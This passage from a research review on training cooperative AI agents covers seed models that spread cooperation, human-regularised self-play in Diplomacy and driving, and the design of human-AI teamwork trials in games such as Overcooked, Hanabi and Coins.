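The same method can spread defection. A seed trained to argue for defecting cut cooperation among untrained Llama models from 62% to 13%. The cooperative seeds' training examples taught them to keep cooperating after being exploited. A team that follows their advice to keep cooperating with a persistent defector loses 6 points a round instead of 3. These seeds are more naively generous than the agents trained with Advantage Alignment.

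#### From a team game to a trading world

Hsing and colleagues next placed the trained model in Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents on a grid need both sugar and spice to live. The agents negotiate in pairs, and either side can break a deal. All had instructions to exploit others. When every agent was a trained model, 91.5% of trading encounters succeeded, compared with 21.6% among untrained models, and 85% of the agents lived to old age, compared with 13%.

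The transfer between two very different games is impressive, and the training clearly outweighed the instructions. But it isn't evidence that cooperation spread, since every agent in the successful population had been trained. To test for spread, Hsing and colleagues mixed seeds with untrained agents that had neutral instructions, and measured how well the untrained agents traded with each other.

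| Share of seeds in the population | Successful trades between untrained agents |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| 20% | 34.5% |
| 40% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 38.2% |

The seeds traded well but hardly changed how untrained agents treated one another until seeds made up half the population. Even then, the benefit came late in the 100-step simulation. Between steps 61 and 80, untrained pairs completed 55% of their trades, compared with 18% in a population without seeds. A good trade reaches only one agent, compared with four for a speech to a team, and many untrained agents had probably grown distrustful before they met enough seeds.

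### When the seed leaves

In another experiment, Hsing and colleagues waited until teams were cooperating steadily and then replaced all the seeds with untrained models.

| Seeds removed | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 82.5% |

So the untrained models kept cooperating to a considerable extent. But comparing these rates with the 24.8% for teams that never had a seed exaggerates the effect, because the researchers chose teams that were already cooperating well. The story also affected how well cooperation lasted. It persisted almost perfectly in a version about sharing vaccines, but Qwen3-14B had already scored 138 out of 150 in that version before any training, in a preliminary comparison of models.

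The seeds probably had not changed the other agents in any lasting way. The untrained models' weights never changed, and the program deleted each round's discussion before the next. A team member that had heard the seed's arguments therefore had much the same information as a newcomer, mainly the results of earlier play. The teams that lost three seeds support this reading, because they cooperated the most even though three of their five members had never met a seed. A record of successful cooperation seems to have been enough to sustain cooperation.

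Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate a lasting norm from the influence of this record, and propose starting a new game with agents that had met a seed. Unless those agents carry some memory into the new game, they will be the same models as before they met the seed. To make the change last, a designer would have to store the seed's arguments where the agents can read them, or change the agents' weights by fine-tuning them on the conversations.

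### Planning social training for a model

A designer who wants to change the weights should probably start from a model that has finished its ordinary post-training, since later stages can undo the effects of social training. If more training has to follow, the designer can keep some social games in the mixture. The designer needs scores from before the social training, after it and after every later stage. These should include the scores of individual runs, because a quarter of runs may fail outright, and small changes in the average then mean little.

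The results of Piche and colleagues support training an agent with current copies of itself, stored earlier versions and some reciprocators that punish greed. The test partners should include a few unconditional cooperators, because the Advantage Alignment agents exploited them. Seeds are useful when the designer controls only one member of a group, but the other members' cooperation then depends on what remains in their prompts.

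The choice of reward depends on what the designer can observe. Advantage Alignment needs the partner's rewards during training, though not afterwards. Rewarding the agent for the players' combined points also requires them, and it produced agents that defectors could easily exploit. A penalty for betraying a cooperator requires knowing only the partner's last move, but someone has to define betrayal in each new setting. Any reward should cover the whole game, so that the agent learns from retaliation and forgiveness in later rounds.

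None of these studies compared the same partners in different orders, though doing so would not take much compute. Each of Piche and colleagues' training runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma took about six hours on one H100 processor. The three-way comparison described earlier, with twenty runs per condition, would take about 360 hours if its runs were as long. The same design in Trust-and-Split would take about 2,900 hours.

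The transfer tests should include a game in which the previously cooperative action hurts both players, with the names and positions of the actions shuffled in every prompt. A model that has only learned to repeat one answer will fail this test. The designer should then replace the payoff table with a description of an everyday conflict, as in the flatmate example or the Concordia scenarios. The games should last long enough for a partner to make a mistake and recover from it, and the prompt should include the whole history.

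## Bringing people in as partners

An agent that does well with unfamiliar programs may not do well with people. People make mistakes, get tired and follow conventions they learned elsewhere. They also adapt to a partner and form opinions about it that affect whether they want to keep working with it.

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, compared people with language models in a conquest game where players race to reach secret goals and can make private, non-binding deals. People preferred simpler deals and were significantly less reliable partners. They also bargained harder, accepting 56.3% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the models. An agent that had practised only with language models would therefore expect people to be more compliant than they are.

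Human mistakes also matter more in cooperation than in competition. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which the agent expects the person to play perfectly. In the competitive game, the agent takes a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it heads for an outcome worth 8 points to both players, but the person takes the wrong turn and both get 1.

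### The first Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues built the simplified Overcooked used in many of the experiments described earlier. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a plate for 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens:

- *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* puts one cook closer to the onion work and the other closer to the serving.
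- *Coordination Ring* is the ring-shaped kitchen described earlier.
- *Forced Coordination* separates the cooks so that neither can deliver a soup alone.
- *Counter Circuit* has a long way round, so passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between two people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They trained one imitator on each half using behaviour cloning, which teaches a network to predict what a person would do in each situation. One imitator served as a training partner, and the other stood in for people in simulated tests.

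Agents trained by self-play or in a small population scored far lower with this stand-in than with partners like themselves, and had trouble matching even the imitator's score. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with the first imitator as its partner scored much higher than either.

In the trial with people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with a single type of agent. The imitator-trained agent earned the highest average score in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the imitator was a poor model of human play. Overall, the imitator-trained agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, it and its human partner also outscored two people playing together.

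The lead was smaller with people than in simulation, probably because people adapted. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving counter even when someone stood in the way. People learned to move, but the imitators could not learn during a game. Part of the self-play agent's score with people therefore came from people adapting to it.

Some participants were not trying to cook. Many of them watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see where it would fail. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 broken or uncooperative games before their main analysis. With the uncooperative games included, the agent's lead over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). An agent will meet people who test its limits, so a trial should report results with and without them.

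Later work weakened the case for training with human data. Fictitious Co-Play used no human data and did better with people than an agent trained with an imitator of people. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work if one agent had to learn many kitchens, which is close to what Jha and colleagues later found.

### Learning from recordings

The easiest way to give an agent human-like partners is to train imitators on recordings of people, but the imitators are unreliable in situations that the recordings don't cover. Carroll and colleagues' imitators sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. An agent trained with such a partner may learn to exploit or work around faults that people don't have.

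More data helps only partly. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) had records of 101,096 two-player games of Hanabi, but still had to improve the agents they had trained to imitate the players. They did this through further self-play, with a penalty for departing from the recorded style. They use the resulting agents as standard test partners. Other researchers can have an agent play 1,000 games with these partners over the internet, but can't download them to train against.

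These test partners represent a particular community, whose members all use the same family of published conventions. The two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released average 23.4 points out of 25, while *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs on the same website. An agent that does well with the test partners can play with skilled members of that community but might still confuse a beginner.

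### Keeping self-play close to human play

A second approach, human-regularised self-play, keeps the agent practising with copies of itself but penalises it for drifting from human behaviour. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues developed it for Diplomacy in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). In this board game, seven players compete for territory in Europe, and nobody can get far without allies. Players can't talk in the "no-press" version, so they must signal their intentions through their moves, for example by supporting another player's attack.

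The researchers first trained an imitator, with policy τ, on human games. During self-play, each player then tries to maximise

*u*(π, π₋ᵢ) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ),

where *u* is the player's expected reward, π is its policy and π₋ᵢ are the policies of the others. The penalty *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)), which is zero when the player acts exactly as the imitator would. If λ is zero, this is ordinary self-play, and if λ is very large, it is imitation.

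If action *a* has an expected reward of *Q*(*a*), the best policy chooses it with a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

Suppose people go left 90% of the time and right 10%. If both directions are equally good, the player copies those proportions. If going right is worth 0.1 more, the player goes right 23% of the time when λ is 0.1 and almost always when λ is 0.01. The penalty therefore makes the player follow human conventions when actions are equally good, but still lets it choose another action that is clearly better.

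Bakhtin and colleagues also let λ vary. During planning, the agent assumes that each player's λ is drawn at random from a range, so that some players stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue reward. The agent itself plays with a low λ, so it expects human behaviour from others without copying all their mistakes.

Two versions of this agent, Diplodocus, played 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The table compares the two versions with agents that used human data differently. An average player would score about 14%.

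| Agent | Human data in training | Score among artificial agents | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Imitators as the other six players | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout | 29% | 26% |

Both versions clearly beat DORA, which had trained by self-play alone. The scores from games with people have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so they don't separate Diplodocus from BRBot, but the scores from games among artificial agents do separate them. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

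However, the penalty doesn't remove an incentive to defect. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, defecting earns 1 or 2 points more than cooperating. If people cooperate half the time and λ is 1, the formula makes the agent defect at least 73% of the time. Human-regularised self-play helps an agent follow human conventions, but its concern for its partner still has to come from the reward or from partners that retaliate.

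#### Half an hour of human driving

Drivers constantly have to coordinate with strangers, and self-play can produce simulated drivers that are safe with each other but alarming to people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data is needed to correct this. Their simulated drivers earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. A penalty kept their behavior close to that of a model trained to imitate a small sample of recorded human driving.

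In the main test, one simulated car drove among recorded traffic. The table also gives collisions when the same policy controlled every car.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions in recorded traffic | Collisions with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
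| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation with fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |

Half an hour of driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. The penalised drivers also kept a greater distance, cut in less and gave way at junctions. They took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scenario, compared with 3.8 for the pure self-play drivers. But they left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios compared with 0.6%.

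The recorded cars can't react, so this test covers only part of driving with people. A recorded driver never brakes for the agent, gets annoyed or takes advantage of its caution. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some agents directly in recorded traffic. These agents had even fewer at-fault collisions there, at 0.2% to 0.3%, but they collided with copies of themselves in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenarios, apparently because they had adapted to traffic that doesn't react to them.

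*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a large pretrained model of human driving instead of a small imitator, and rewarded each action according to its probability under that model. Its drivers scored 0.741 on a standard measure of realism, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model tested. The drivers are meant to be realistic traffic for testing other cars, so they could also serve as human-like partners in a staged programme.

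### Live partners

Only live people can adapt to an agent as it learns, but they are far too slow to be its main training partners. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their driving agents on 20 billion steps of experience, or about 63 years of driving. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) consider direct human feedback almost never practical during this kind of training.

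Carroll and colleagues suggest a more efficient use of people's time. The designer lets people play with the current agent, adds the games to the recordings, retrains the imitator and continues training the agent with it. After several rounds, the imitator has learned from people who were responding to this agent, including those who got in its way. Carroll and colleagues did not try this, and all the studies described here used live people only to test finished agents.

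### What people say about their partners

People can score well with an agent and still not like working with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked 29 people to play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. They did not know which agent was which, and the order varied.

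The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71). Yet participants favoured SmartBot over the other-play agent on seven of eight direct comparisons, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood better. Opinions were split on the eighth, mental workload. Some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

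Three participants came within a point of a perfect game with the other-play agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with that agent, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Experienced players disliked the other-play agent most, while novices rated the two about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner prevents this.

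The sample was small, and people might have come to like the other-play agent if they had played more than six games each. But the later study by Siu and colleagues, with 241 participants and a wider range of agents, also found that the final score only weakly predicted which agents people liked. Better predictors included how varied an agent's actions were, how well it played with unrelated agents and how often it made moves that looked irrational, such as discarding a card already known to be playable. Designers can measure all of these before recruiting participants.

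#### Warmth and competence

In Hanabi, even an annoying partner shares the person's goal. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) studied people's impressions of agents in Coins, the game described earlier in which players can take each other's coins. The researchers trained selfish agents and agents that aimed for equal rewards, then made a clumsy version of each by replacing half its actions with random ones. Participants earned money for their points and rated each agent's warmth (how warm and well-intentioned it seemed) and competence.

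In the first two experiments, with 200 people in total, these ratings were a better predictor of which agents people preferred than the points people had earned with each agent. People preferred agents they considered warm and, surprisingly, also tended to prefer agents they considered less competent. A simple explanation for the selfish agents is that the less competent ones take fewer of the person's coins.

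Another 301 people played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their ratings of the agent's warmth again predicted the choice, but their ratings of its competence did not. A statistical model based on the ratings fit the choices better than one based on the person's score (0.242 versus 0.101, on a scale from 0 to 1). The choice is a useful measure because it has consequences for the person, who might otherwise just give the answer the researchers seem to want.

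Popularity can also be a sign that an agent is easy to exploit. Some participants admitted taking coins from the fair-minded agents because it was easy, and several felt guilty about it. These agents had trained only with copies of themselves, so they had never needed to guard against exploitation. A designer who trained agents to maximise warmth ratings might produce agents with the naive generosity described earlier, or agents that seem friendly while taking more than their share.

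### When people should enter the sequence

None of these studies varied when people, or models of people, entered training while keeping the amount of exposure the same, so there is no direct evidence on the best time to introduce them. Two results are still relevant.

Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with a competent imitator of humans from the start often never learned to cook, because the imitator earned the reward for both. So in four kitchens, they began with self-play and gradually replaced it with the imitator, which they report improved performance. In Coordination Ring, for example, the agent played only with copies of itself for 2 million steps and only with the imitator after 6 million. In Forced Coordination, they used the imitator from the beginning, because an agent that did nothing there would earn nothing. So the case for delaying human partners is strongest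 when the agent can leave the work to them. But they did not test a constant mixture of copies and imitators, which might have prevented the problem just as well.

The Diplomacy agents suggest that an early phase of human data is not enough. DNVI started from a human imitator, then drifted away from human play as it trained by self-play. It finished only slightly ahead of DORA, which used no human data. Diplodocus, which kept the penalty throughout, still predicted human moves well as its scores rose. The agents also differed in training method and in how much human data they used, so timing may explain only part of the gap. Still, the drift resembles the forgetting in Lifelong Hanabi.

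A proper test could use the three-way comparison described earlier, with copies and a frozen imitator as the two kinds of partner, and then pair all the agents with new people. People would be unsuitable as partners during training because they behave differently with a beginner than with a capable agent.

Until somebody runs such a test, the most sensible plan is to lightly penalize the agent for departing from recorded human play, from the start and in every later phase. Live people should join once the agent can do its share of the work, in several short rounds with retraining in between. The designer should reserve other people, both novices and experts, for the final test.

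### What to measure in a trial

A trial needs several measures because the joint score can hide how an agent treats its partner. Suppose an agent and a person playing Coins each collect 12 coins of their own colour, for a joint score of 24. If the agent also takes four of the person's coins, and the person loses 2 points for each, the agent's score rises to 16 and the person's drops to 4. The joint score falls by only a sixth, to 20, while the person loses two thirds of their reward.

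| What to find out | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Did the team do well? | Joint score, compared with two people together and with the person beside an agent that stands still |
| Who did the work? | Each player's share of the completed tasks, and how often each had to give way |
| Did the agent exploit the person? | The person's own reward compared with playing alone, and whether the agent takes more from people who don't retaliate |
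| Did the person exploit the agent? | The same comparisons with the roles reversed |
| Did the agent avoid the person? | The share of the person's offers of help that it left unused |
| Would the person choose it again? | A real choice between another round with the agent and a round alone |
| What did the person think of it? | Ratings of warmth, competence, trust and predictability |

For the ratings, designers can use the questionnaire from *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which has scales for how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team. The paper draws on 409 participants, 94 of whom played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

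People should play enough rounds to get used to the agent, since scores in the 29-person Hanabi study rose with practice. The designer should record how each measure changes from the first round to the last. If the joint score rises while the person's share of the work grows and the agent's behaviour stays the same, the person has adapted to the agent.
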